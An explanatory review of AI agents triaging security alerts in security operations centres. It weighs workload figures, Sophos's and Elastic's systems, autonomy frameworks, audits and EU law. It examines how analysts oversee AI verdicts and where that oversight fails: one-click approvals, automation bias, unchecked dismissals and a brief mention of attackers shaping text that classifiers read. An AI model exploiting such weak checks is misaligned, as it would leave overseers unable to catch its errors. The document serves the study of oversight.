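For alerts about possible theft of Windows credentials, the agent correctly closed about 90% of the harmless alerts it learned from, but about 47% of later ones, mainly because of new software. Programs that had not appeared among the harmless training alerts, such as newly installed security tools, produced 88% of the later harmless alerts. The agent still caught all 19 threats, so the outdated instructions only added work for analysts.

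The other kind of failure appeared in alerts about suspicious programs running on company machines. The agent caught all 40 threats in the first set but only 81% of the 60 later ones, missing about 12. The same model caught 77% without any learned instructions, so the instructions improved detection only slightly on later alerts. The agent may have missed more threats than this, because the test would have counted its dismissal of an attack as correct if an analyst had also wrongly dismissed it.

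Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the alerts the agent closes, and relearning from recent decisions if accuracy drops or a check finds a missed threat. Their method discards older examples, which keeps the instructions current but could remove the only example of a rare attack. Attackers can also influence some of the text and logs that a classifier reads, and the tests of REFINE don't cover this.

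How long an answer stays useful depends on what it describes. "This address belongs to our scanner" remains true until somebody reassigns the address, while "yes, that was me" covers only one event. After an employee confirms using a command, however, Dropbox's bot stops asking about it for a while, on the reasoning that repeated uses in the same context are probably by the same person. This is sensible for a short period and spares people tiresome questions, but an intruder who takes over the account during that period might also avoid being questioned. A SOC that stores such answers should attach the account, machine and program to each one and give it an expiry time.

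### How the question shapes the answer

In Slack's example, the bot tells the employee it has seen them run a command and asks them to type "acknowledge". This is a leading question because it assumes they ran the command and only lets them agree. Somebody in a hurry may type the word without checking. Dropbox's bot asks whether the employee took the action and requests a short explanation, which is harder to give without thinking if they didn't do it. Dropzone says its interviewer avoids leading questions, but gives no evidence of how this affects the answers.

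Showing the AI's provisional verdict could also bias the answer. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the attack far more often than those working without AI. Those analysts were classifying emails rather than answering questions, but a message such as "This looks like routine maintenance, can you confirm?" puts a person in much the same position. The classifier can easily avoid this by withholding its verdict until the person has answered.

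The question also has to describe the event in words the person recognises. Markert and colleagues reviewed 72 real login notifications. Some identified a phone as "SM-S908B/DS" instead of a Samsung Galaxy S22, and only 21% had a section explaining why the notification had been sent. An employee who can't tell what a question refers to may deny their own activity or, worse, claim somebody else's as their own.

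A classifier could make answers easier to check by leaving a detail it already has out of the question. For the AnyDesk alert, it might ask the server's owner, "What work did you arrange on this server last night?" A reply that names AnyDesk and the right time is better evidence than a bare "yes". An intruder would know those details too, so the classifier would still need to confirm the respondent's identity through a second channel. Open questions also take longer to answer. An honest owner may misremember the time, so a mismatch would be a reason to escalate the alert but not proof of an attack.

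## Does asking for context reduce the workload or move it?

Asking for context probably saves a company work overall, but it moves part of the remaining work from analysts to the employees who answer. A SOC that counts only its own analysts' hours will therefore overstate the saving. Four costs matter, and a system can lower one while raising another:

- the number of alerts that analysts review;
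- the minutes they spend on each alert;
- the interruptions to people who answer questions;
- the time an attack may continue while the classifier waits.

### A queue of 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst spends 10 minutes on each, so manual triage takes about 167 hours. *From Hype to ROI* assumes the same volume for a large company and the same time for a low-severity alert. As an illustration, suppose an AI instead settles 80% of the alerts by itself, asks an employee a two-minute question about 15%, and escalates 5% to analysts, who spend 15 minutes on each. The questions take 5 hours and the escalations 12.5, a total of 17.5 hours. If the employee also loses five minutes of concentration with each question, the total is 30 hours.

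| Workflow | Analysts' hours | Employees' hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts triage everything | 166.7 | 0 | 166.7 |
| AI asks, no lost concentration | 12.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| AI asks, 5 minutes lost per question | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30 |
| AI asks, 15 minutes lost per question | 12.5 | 42.5 | 55 |
| AI escalates instead of asking | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The SOC's own records would show 12.5 hours in all three rows where the AI asks.

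Most of the saving comes from the 800 alerts that the AI settles without asking anybody. The right comparison for the questions themselves is the last row, in which analysts investigate those 150 alerts as well. Asking saves time overall only if each question takes the person asked less than 15 minutes, including lost concentration. A SOC that is short of analysts might ask anyway, because asking frees 37.5 analyst hours however much time it takes from other people.

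The calculation overstates the AI's benefit in two ways. First, it assumes that every answer settles the alert, but about 12% of the answers in the earlier worked example were "no". At that rate, 17 more alerts would go to analysts, adding about four hours. Second, it compares the AI with a SOC that has no other automation, but an AI saves no time by settling alerts that existing software already closes. In *From Hype to ROI*, older software handles most of the 1,000 alerts and only 208 reach a person. Those take about 69 hours at the paper's 10, 30 or 60 minutes per alert, depending on severity.

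The paper's model also counts the time analysts spend checking an AI's work. When the output is right, a task takes a fraction η of the usual time, including prompting and checking. When it is wrong, the analyst redoes the task and loses a further fraction β. If the AI is right with probability E, the average time, as a share of manual work, is

Eη + (1 − E)(1 + β)

For example, an assistant that halves the time spent on an alert when it is right and adds 20% when it is wrong would save 43% of the time overall at 90% accuracy, but 22% at 60% accuracy.

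The paper finds most configurations unprofitable once it includes the costs of the technology and of introducing it. Autonomy made the largest difference. With the most accurate models and little uncertainty, full autonomy raised the introduction cost a SOC could afford from about 10% of its operating costs to 80–90%. Removing the extra time for rework raised it only to 20%. But the simulation assumes somebody detects and redoes every wrong answer. Under full autonomy nobody would be checking, so the result leaves out the attacks the AI would miss.

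### What an interruption takes

The five-minute figure for lost concentration may be too low. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) puts the time developers need to rebuild their working context at 15–30 minutes. At 15 minutes, asking takes longer in total than sending the same alerts to analysts, and at 30 minutes the total for the queue is 92.5 hours. Developers in the study also never resumed 29% of the tasks they had interrupted or switched away from, though some of those tasks may not have needed finishing.

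A bot would question developers as well as other employees, but a security question may disturb them less than these figures suggest. *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017), which draws on 5,076 recorded tasks of 19 developers, found interruptions more disruptive when they required a change of context, had a different priority or came in the afternoon. A question about a command somebody typed two minutes ago requires little change of context, but one about last night's AnyDesk session requires more because the server's owner has to stop and remember.

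The classifier can avoid some interruptions by searching longer before it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several AI agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search records for a missing fact, work on other parts of its task, or ask. The model penalises delay, searching, notifying the person and answering separately. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first, so the person is still notified but doesn't have to answer.

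Let p be the chance that the records contain the fact, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]

Suppose there is a 60% chance that a change ticket exists and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, there is still a 16% chance that the ticket exists, but the next search has only an 8% chance of finding it, so asking may take less work than searching again.

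When several agents have questions for the same person, answering one delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each task separately is always optimal. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. They assume that every answer is correct, and their test with real AI agents involved purchasing tasks, so a SOC shouldn't expect the same percentages. But it would face the same problem if ten alerts all needed an answer from one system administrator.

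### While the question waits

An intruder can keep working until somebody answers. *From Hype to ROI* cites an average breakout time of 48 minutes in 2024, from the security company CrowdStrike. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. If the owner of the server in the AnyDesk example is asleep at 2:40 and reads the message at 9:00, the intruder has had more than six hours.

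The classifier therefore needs a time limit for answers, such as the few minutes that Slack's bot allows, but each unanswered question then sends an alert to an analyst. If a third of the 150 questions in the example go unanswered, analysts receive 50 more alerts and the total time rises from 30 hours to about 37, even if nobody spends time on the unanswered messages.

A SOC could also group its questions. *Calm Agent* (2026) warns that this reduces interruptions but may delay urgent decisions. If one analyst on duty answers all 150 questions in hourly batches, and each interruption wastes five minutes of concentration, the 24 batches waste 2 hours instead of 12.5. But a question might wait an hour, which is longer than the average breakout time, so batches suit only activity that could do little harm in the meantime.

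Another option is to suspend the account until somebody answers. Analysts interviewed by Thurner and colleagues disagreed about such automatic actions. One considered them too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous than a mistake because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. That may be true for the SOC, but an employee who was working legitimately loses a day of work.

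### Closing 61% of alerts at Sophos

The best evidence on automatic closure in a working SOC comes from *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* by Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025). AACT is a classifier at Sophos, a security company whose SOC monitors other organisations' networks. It learns from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and across all customers, and doesn't ask anyone for context. It then estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate a new alert and closes the alert if that chance is below a threshold.

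Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false-negative rate was 1.36%, where a false negative is an alert it closed that should have been investigated. Sophos estimates this rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed, drawn from every alert category. This is a much better test than a simulation, although an attack that both AACT and the analyst dismiss would count as a correct closure.

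A low false-negative rate can still mean many missed alerts. In the six-month dataset used to develop AACT, analysts investigated 161,886 alerts. At the live false-negative rate, AACT would have closed about another 2,200 that deserved investigation. Turcotte and colleagues estimate that the live system wrongly closes less than one alert a week per customer. In all but two cases, the same security event had raised another alert that AACT handled correctly. AACT missed the other two events entirely because analysts had mislabelled alerts it learned from. The true number of missed events may be higher, since Sophos can count only those that somebody later discovered.

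The number of alerts probably fell by a larger percentage than the hours of work, because the remaining alerts were more likely to need a full investigation. Analysts investigated 13% of the 1,202,868 alerts in the development dataset. Removing the alerts that AACT had closed left 474,034, of which analysts had investigated 34%.

Removing 61% of the alerts would save 53% of the time if an alert worth investigating took twice as long as one that analysts dismiss, which is in line with the step counts in Kersten and colleagues' field study. Triage at Sophos usually takes between 1 and 16 minutes. If a dismissal took 2 minutes and an investigation 16, the saving would be only 31%.

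Customers also do some of the checking. Sophos sends them its investigations to review, and they report most of the mislabelled alerts, which Sophos corrects before retraining AACT. Their reviews provide useful context because they know their own networks, but the SOC's workload doesn't include this work.

### Do analysts work faster with an AI?

AACT reduces the number of alerts that analysts see, while other tools aim to reduce the time analysts spend on each one. In a trial by the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, 148 people with varying experience of SOC work or incident response investigated two simulated alerts that had already been escalated, one about access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work manually or with a product from Dropzone AI, the vendor of the interviewing agent described earlier.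 Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

Participants who used the product finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. The headline figure of "22–29% more accurate" refers to percentage points. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that 97% of participants with the product reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of those without it. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the group without the product, which would reduce the advantage to 11 and 4 points. The Alliance's figures are more likely to be right because they match its headline.

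Random assignment makes this good evidence that the product helped with these two alerts, but it doesn't show how often an AI would mislead analysts across the range of alerts a SOC receives. In the example queue, faster investigation would affect only the 50 escalations. If those took 45–61% less time, analysts would save 5.6 to 7.6 hours, less than the 12.5 hours that employees lose to interruptions at five minutes per question.

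The Alliance also measured how many of seven expected steps each participant covered. The score fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the assisted group between the first alert and the second. The Alliance attributes the fall to fatigue, but participants investigated only two alerts. The second was of a different kind and may have been harder to cover fully.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a Microsoft study of real incidents, compared 89 adopters of a generative AI tool with 88 similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve an incident, although the difference was statistically significant only in the third month. Resolution time includes the time an incident spends waiting for attention, so a 30% fall may shorten an intruder's stay without reducing analysts' work by 30%.

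The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause. Companies chose whether to adopt the tool, whereas a trial would assign it by chance, so the groups should otherwise be much alike. A company that buys an AI tool may also hire analysts or improve its detection rules in the same months, and either could shorten resolution times. Matching adopters with similar non-adopters removes only the differences that the researchers can measure.

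*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty. It associates adoption with 23% fewer alerts per incident and a 68% lower chance that a closed incident is reopened, though the second result weakened under other statistical assumptions. Fewer reopened incidents could mean that analysts made fewer mistakes, or that people noticed fewer of them. For alerts about confidential data leaving a company, analysts at adopting organisations classified real cases 18% faster but were not significantly faster on false alarms. If the same is true in triage, where most alerts are benign, such a tool would save little time.

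The other measured savings also have limits. Analysts at the university SOC estimated from memory how long the work took by hand, and most of the gain in Microsoft's phishing trial came from emails that nobody read.

### Are the remaining alerts harder?

AACT reduced the share of benign alerts in the analysts' queue from about 87% to 66%. In the 2023 experiment on false alarm rates described earlier, participants were slower and less precise when more of the alarms were false. A queue with a smaller share of false alarms might therefore help analysts judge the remaining alerts, even if each one takes longer.

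A classifier that asks for context may not shorten analysts' day, because many SOCs already leave alerts unexamined. In a 2023 survey by the vendor Vectra AI, cited in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), 67% of alerts went unexamined. A team with that backlog would probably spend any time it saved on alerts it used to ignore, and it might also turn on broader detection rules. Ndichu and colleagues trace alert fatigue to the conflict between rules designed to miss little and analysts' limited time, and automation does not remove that conflict.

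Exhaustion has causes besides the number of alerts. *Cyber Exodus* (2026) reviews research in which incident responders named the unpredictable timing of incidents as a leading source of stress. An AI that closes routine alerts still leaves the urgent ones to analysts, and its questions can arrive at any hour. An older ethnography in the same review attributes burnout in a corporate SOC to human, technical and managerial causes that interact over time. These studies don't measure whether AI triage changes stress among security staff.

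### Do analysts lose practice?

Analysts who no longer triage routine alerts could lose the skills they need for difficult ones, though most of the support for this worry is conjecture. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed expected a generation that relied on language models completely, and asked how many people could still read a conventional map. The researchers classify this effect as anticipated rather than observed. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating entry-level tasks may remove the work newcomers learn from. It quotes Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the work by hand.

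The closest observation, from *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of analyst training, is that analysts can forget how to use particular tools after they stop using them, for example when they change jobs. The ability to recognise an attack may last longer than the memory of where a search function is. The study also suggests that routine work is not always good practice, since analysts who never move beyond written playbooks tend to stagnate and burn out. Language models may also help with training. A security chief interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said that new employees learned much faster with a model that generated exercises for them.

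A classifier that relies on analysts for context could also reduce the experience they need to provide it. The university analysts could tell the agent that Cloudflare tunnels were common on their campus because they had handled many such alerts. Banstola and colleagues describe a SOC in which triage is also how students learn the job. If an AI closed every tunnel alert there, students who joined later would have less basis for answering its questions about tunnels. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but sending analysts a sample of closable alerts, as Sophos does, would give them some of that practice.

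## When is the analyst a meaningful check?

An analyst is a meaningful check on an AI if they correct a substantial share of its errors without overturning many of its correct labels. People who answer an AI's questions often can't do this, because they supply a fact and never see the resulting label.

In the AnyDesk example, suppose the classifier asks the server's owner whether anyone planned work for last night. The owner, thinking of a different server, says yes, and the classifier closes the alert. The owner doesn't know this, or that the session came from an unfamiliar country, so has no reason to object. Anyone who reads the record later will see that a person confirmed the activity and may wrongly assume that a person also reviewed the verdict.

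An analyst who decides the case sees the proposed label and the evidence, and can reject the label. The SOC could give the owner a limited chance to object too, by reporting the outcome: "We closed an alert about AnyDesk on the payroll server because you said you had arranged this work." That would let the owner spot the mix-up over servers. It wouldn't help if the owner had fallen for a fake support call, so someone with access to the logs still needs to be able to see the case.

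Analysts can be a weak check even when they make every decision. In Microsoft's phishing trial, their miss rate was 46% after a wrong AI verdict, compared with 17% without the AI.

### What a reviewer needs

Analysts can't correct a wrong dismissal if they never see the alert. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes CyberAlly, an AI assistant that helped a team defend a port in simulated attacks. CyberAlly archived the alerts it labelled benign and sent the suspicious ones to the analysts for review, so they could catch its false alarms but had little chance of catching real threats it had archived. The analysts came to trust CyberAlly as it proved accurate, but they were judging it mainly on the alerts it had flagged.

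Analysts need a searchable record of which alerts the AI dismissed and why. Somebody has to check a sample of those alerts, but analysts don't have to read them all.

Analysts also need evidence that doesn't come from the AI's summary. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* (Musquez, 2026) describes three AI agents that triage alerts in Elastic's own SOC. The first compares the alert with past cases, the second searches for evidence and reaches a verdict, and the third writes a summary for the analyst. The third agent is instructed to write an opening for somebody "who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". The summary also links to the searches behind the verdict, so an analyst can check that the results are genuine. But if the second agent found nothing because it searched the wrong machine's logs, repeating the search will find nothing again. The analyst should consult at least one source that the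 agent didn't select, such as the change ticket.

That takes time. Analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw the AI's verdicts spent about two minutes on each email, so reviewing 1,000 verdicts would take about 33 hours. An analyst who had to approve them all in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each.

Analysts need the authority to overrule the AI, and doing so shouldn't take much more effort than agreeing with it. Analysts using CyberAlly could reverse its actions, and did so when it blocked something by mistake. At Elastic, a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. An analyst who disagrees has to choose a closing reason and can add an explanation of what the AI got wrong. If managers also judge analysts by how many cases they close, the easiest course is to agree. An equally quick button for escalating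 the case would reduce that pressure.

Local knowledge lets an analyst see that a plausible verdict is wrong. The university analysts, for example, knew that Cloudflare tunnels were common on their campus. Elastic now gives its agents some of this knowledge, including instructions for each detection rule and whether the user has recently joined the company or is about to leave. As the AI gets more of the records, an analyst who reads the same records has less to add, and the check depends more on information outside them, such as what the server's owner says on the phone.

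Finally, analysts need to hear about their mistakes. An analyst who approves a wrong dismissal normally gets no sign of the error, and may conclude that quick approval is safe. Elastic's system sends information about past errors to the agents. Audit results should go to the analysts as well.

### What 92% agreement measures

Analysts stopped reading Elastic's first AI summaries, which were wrong about 40% of the time, because reading a wrong summary took longer than triaging the case by hand. After the SOC gave the agents more context, the agents' verdicts matched the analysts' closing reasons 92% of the time, up from 60%. Analysts now clear most alerts with one click.

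The agents probably improved. The SOC added the button after the other changes, and the earlier agents lacked obviously relevant information. But the 92% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the SOC misses. If the AI dismisses an attack and the analyst approves the dismissal, Elastic's dashboard counts the verdict as correct. Benign alerts can also dominate such a figure. In Musquez's example, a rule has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An AI that labelled all 50 alerts false positives would score 96% and miss both attacks.

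An analyst's agreement with the agents may also make them more likely to reach the same verdict later. The instructions for the agent that studies past cases say that the analyst's closing reason "should be seen as the truth". If an analyst approves a dismissal without reading it, the case becomes part of the history that the agents consult for the next 30 days. This history helps the agents when an analyst has openly corrected an error. In one case, the agent found that it had previously rated similar alerts too severely. The history doesn't help with errors that the analyst also made.

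### Should trust earn an AI more autonomy?

Mohsin and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy, inspired by the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handles every alert |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Decides |
| 2 | Automates routine work and proposes responses | Approves critical actions |
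| 3 | Carries out defined tasks alone | Supervises and handles exceptions |
| 4 | Does most of the SOC's work | Audits and sets policy |

A SOC would choose a level for each task and raise it as the AI proves reliable. The framework expresses this as a formula for autonomy, A:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the AI. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights, and human involvement is 1 − A.

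It makes sense to grant less autonomy for risky tasks and more to an AI that has earned it, but the formula does this badly. For a simple but risky task, with C = 0.2, R = 0.8 and both weights at 0.5, an AI that nobody trusts at all still gets an autonomy of 0.5, which is Level 2. An AI that analysts trust completely gets full autonomy, however risky the task.

Trust is a weighted average of how well the AI explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is. With equal weights, an AI that explains itself perfectly and is never uncertain scores 0.77 for trust even if its past performance rates only 0.3. That score gives it an autonomy of 0.88 on the risky task, close to Level 4. A fluent, overconfident AI would therefore score well, even though fluency and overconfidence make errors hard to notice.

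Treating human involvement as what remains after subtracting autonomy also means measuring a person's formal control, so an analyst who approves every verdict without reading it counts as much as one who investigates. The formula doesn't distinguish between deciding a case and answering a question about it either.

At Level 3, analysts review the AI's work periodically or step in when it flags uncertainty or a new kind of attack. Only the periodic review could catch an error that the AI makes confidently. The framework says analysts should stay involved with automatically dismissed alerts at Levels 2 and 3, but it doesn't specify how many they should check. CyberAlly archived its benign alerts even though it worked mostly at Level 2.

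In the exercises, investigations took one hour instead of three, the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and false positives fell from 70% to 35%. Mohsin and colleagues say that misclassifications were rare but don't count the attacks that CyberAlly archived. An assistant can halve false alarms by dismissing more alerts of every kind, including real attacks, so the exercises don't show whether the team was any safer. Raising autonomy gradually is still good advice, provided the SOC bases each increase on measured errors and counts wrong dismissals separately.

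### Planting known errors

A SOC can measure how well its analysts catch the AI's errors by testing them on alerts whose correct verdict it already knows. It can replay a recorded attack through its detection tools, as Kersten and colleagues did, and see whether the AI dismisses the alert and whether anybody notices. Or it can reverse the AI's verdict on an alert that experts have already investigated, as Bono did, which tests the analyst separately from the AI.

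The SOC should then calculate the share of wrong labels that analysts correct and the share of right labels that they overturn. It needs both because a reviewer who escalated everything would correct every wrong dismissal, and one who tossed a coin would correct half of them.

In Microsoft's trial, analysts corrected 54% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts and overturned 14% of the correct ones. Those rates make analysts a useful check on a queue of reported emails in which a fifth are attacks. They would be a poor check on the 10,000 alerts in the table near the start, where the classifier dismissed 9,490 harmless alerts and one attack. At the same rates, analysts would have about a 50% chance of catching the attack and would escalate about 1,300 harmless alerts.

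Using the earlier figures of 30 minutes lost to a needless escalation and 1,000 to a missed attack, review would lose more time than it saves if those analysts overturned more than about 18 of the 9,490 correct dismissals, or one in 500, even before counting the time the review takes. The same analyst can be a meaningful check on one queue and a burden on another, so a SOC where attacks are rare has to choose carefully which dismissals to send for review.

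Fifty planted errors give a rough estimate. If analysts catch 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Analysts may also be more alert than usual if they meet planted errors much more often than real ones, so the test probably overstates their usual catch rate somewhat. The SOC should tell analysts that tests happen but not when, and somebody must be ready to stop an analyst from disabling a real account over a fake attack. In a system like Elastic's, the team would also have to keep the planted cases out of the history that the agents learn from.

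### What a clean audit proves

Planted errors show how analysts respond to mistakes. To find out how many mistakes the AI makes, a SOC can take a random sample of the alerts the AI closed and investigate them properly.

Suppose an AI closes 10,000 alerts, and the SOC audits 300 and finds no attacks. If the closed alerts include D attacks, each has a 97% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that the audit misses them all is about

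0.97^D

This falls to 5% when D is about 98. The SOC can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the closed alerts were attacks, which still allows about 100 missed attacks. The next table gives the result for larger audits, assuming each alert takes ten minutes and the auditors make no mistakes.

| Alerts audited, of 10,000 closed | Missed attacks still plausible if the audit finds none | Time |
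|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 100 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | about 28 | 167 hours |
| 2,500 | about 10 | 417 hours |
| 5,000 | about 4 | 833 hours |

When attacks are rare, finding no attacks in an audit of 300 dismissed alerts is only weak evidence that the classifier is catching them. In the earlier table, only 10 of the 10,000 alerts were attacks. If the classifier had dismissed all ten, an audit of 300 dismissals would still include none of them 74% of the time.

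Regular audits are more informative because the results add up. A SOC that audits 300 closed alerts a week for a year and finds no attacks can bring the limit down to about 2 in 10,000. This requires the AI and the alerts to stay much the same all year, which is a lot to assume given how quickly the lessons in REFINE went out of date.

A SOC can also concentrate its audit on riskier dismissals. If 1,000 of the 10,000 closed alerts involve remote-access tools or administrator accounts, and an audit of 300 of those finds no missed attacks, then the group plausibly contains at most about eight. That result doesn't show how many attacks were missed among the other 9,000, so part of the audit should still sample at random from all closed alerts.

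Auditors make mistakes too. If they caught attacks at the same rate as the analysts in Microsoft's trial who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict, the AI could have missed up to about 180 attacks despite a clean audit of 300, instead of up to 100. If they caught attacks at the rate of the analysts who worked without the AI, the limit would be about 120. Hiding the AI's verdict from auditors is therefore worth doing, and it takes almost no effort.

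### Ways to strengthen the check

Outside audits, analysts could also record their own label before they see the AI's. The evidence that this would help is indirect, because Microsoft's trial didn't test it. Recording a label first also doesn't fully prevent analysts from abandoning a correct answer, as some participants in the intrusion experiment by Tariq and colleagues did after consulting GPT-4. Analysts would also have to investigate every alert fully, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. The method suits audits and a small number of high-risk alerts better than the whole queue.

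Another remedy is to require more proof to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA has such a rule, but no people took part in its tests. A SOC could apply the rule to analysts by requiring whoever closes an alert to cite the record that shows the activity was permitted. For the AnyDesk alert, that might be a change ticket covering this server, account and time. Elastic's one-click button does the reverse by writing the closure notes for the analyst. The written findings that Kersten and colleagues required from some recruits may have helped in the same way as stricter proof. Where records are poor, this requirement will send more harmless alerts to investigation. It still looks like the best option for everyday triage, because it adds work only when someone wants to close an alert, which is when an error would otherwise go unnoticed.

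A confidence display could also reflect the harm that each kind of error does. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a corrected probability, a label for uncertain cases and a recommendation based on the 9.1% threshold. In a simulation, they compared this with a display of uncorrected confidence, and assumed that analysts who saw uncorrected confidence would escalate only alerts that scored 70% or more. With that display, one classifier's misses were 37% higher than with no confidence shown. The other's misses barely changed, and its false alarms fell so much that the combined harm from its misses and false alarms was slightly lower than with no confidence shown.

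The simulation assumed that analysts using the proposed display follow every recommendation. The planned study should test that assumption by having 25 graduate-level students and 15 practitioners triage the same alerts with all three displays, in varying order. But if the recommendations were good, an analyst who followed all of them would score well while providing no check on them. The study would need to report separately what participants did when the recommendation was wrong.

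### Should the AI close alerts by itself?

Most SOCs that use AI are still cautious about letting it decide or act alone. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, in which 57% of teams running AI in the SOC required a person to review every verdict. Only 30% let the AI carry out even low-risk actions automatically.

Advocates of automation think analysts' time is too valuable to spend on noise. In an interview sponsored by Elastic, *Elastic targets AI-powered SOC with Alert Zero to eliminate alert fatigue* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), Elastic's general manager of security, Mike Nichols, compares analysts to detectives who spend all day writing traffic tickets. He wants only validated attacks to reach analysts.

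Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* describes a product that closes alerts automatically only if the customer enables this, and only when the AI labels an alert a false positive with confidence above a chosen threshold. Elastic recommends first comparing the AI's labels with analysts' decisions, then enabling automatic closure one rule at a time. It also advises customers to monitor missed attacks more closely than queue length. In its own SOC, Elastic now lets AI close 12% of cases without an analyst.

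Other practitioners want a person to make every final decision. Sacra's *Avoiding Incorrect Decisions in SOC Automation* reports on an interview with the security chief of an unnamed Fortune 500 company, where an AI agent marks duplicates and likely false positives but a person closes them. The company considers a wrong dismissal more dangerous than a slow review. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, uses the breach of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, to argue that AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert. In that 2023 attack, intruders hid malware in a genuine, digitally signed update, so checking the program's signature would have given false reassurance.

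Security Arsenal, a security provider, urges SOCs to "resist pressure to let agents auto-close alerts" and recommends Elastic's one-click approval instead, in which the analyst confirms or overrules the AI in seconds. At five seconds each, glancing at 1,000 dismissals takes 83 minutes, which is enough time to audit about eight of them properly. Glancing at them all would catch more attacks than auditing eight at random, even if analysts spotted only one in 120 of the wrong dismissals. Quick approval may therefore well be worth the time, provided analysts don't also escalate many harmless alerts. But a SOC might count it as a full review and see no need for audits. Planting wrong dismissals would show how often analysts catch them. If they almost never do, the SOC is in effect closing alerts automatically, even though its records show that an analyst approved each one.

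### Does the law require oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override the output and staying aware of automation bias. The requirement probably doesn't apply to ordinary alert triage. The closest category on the Act's list of high-risk uses is AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity or water supply, but recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's examples of out-of-scope systems include one that closely resembles a SOC's, an AI system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic for unusual patterns. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* finds the same exclusion in the Commission's draft guidelines.

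The word "solely" leaves some doubt about systems that do more than triage. In one of the port exercises, CyberAlly isolated the controllers of a simulated train. If a provider sold such a system partly to prevent accidents, it might count as a safety component. Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, a system's safety function depends on whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A company that used triage data to evaluate its employees would also have to consider the Act's separate category for employment.

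None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
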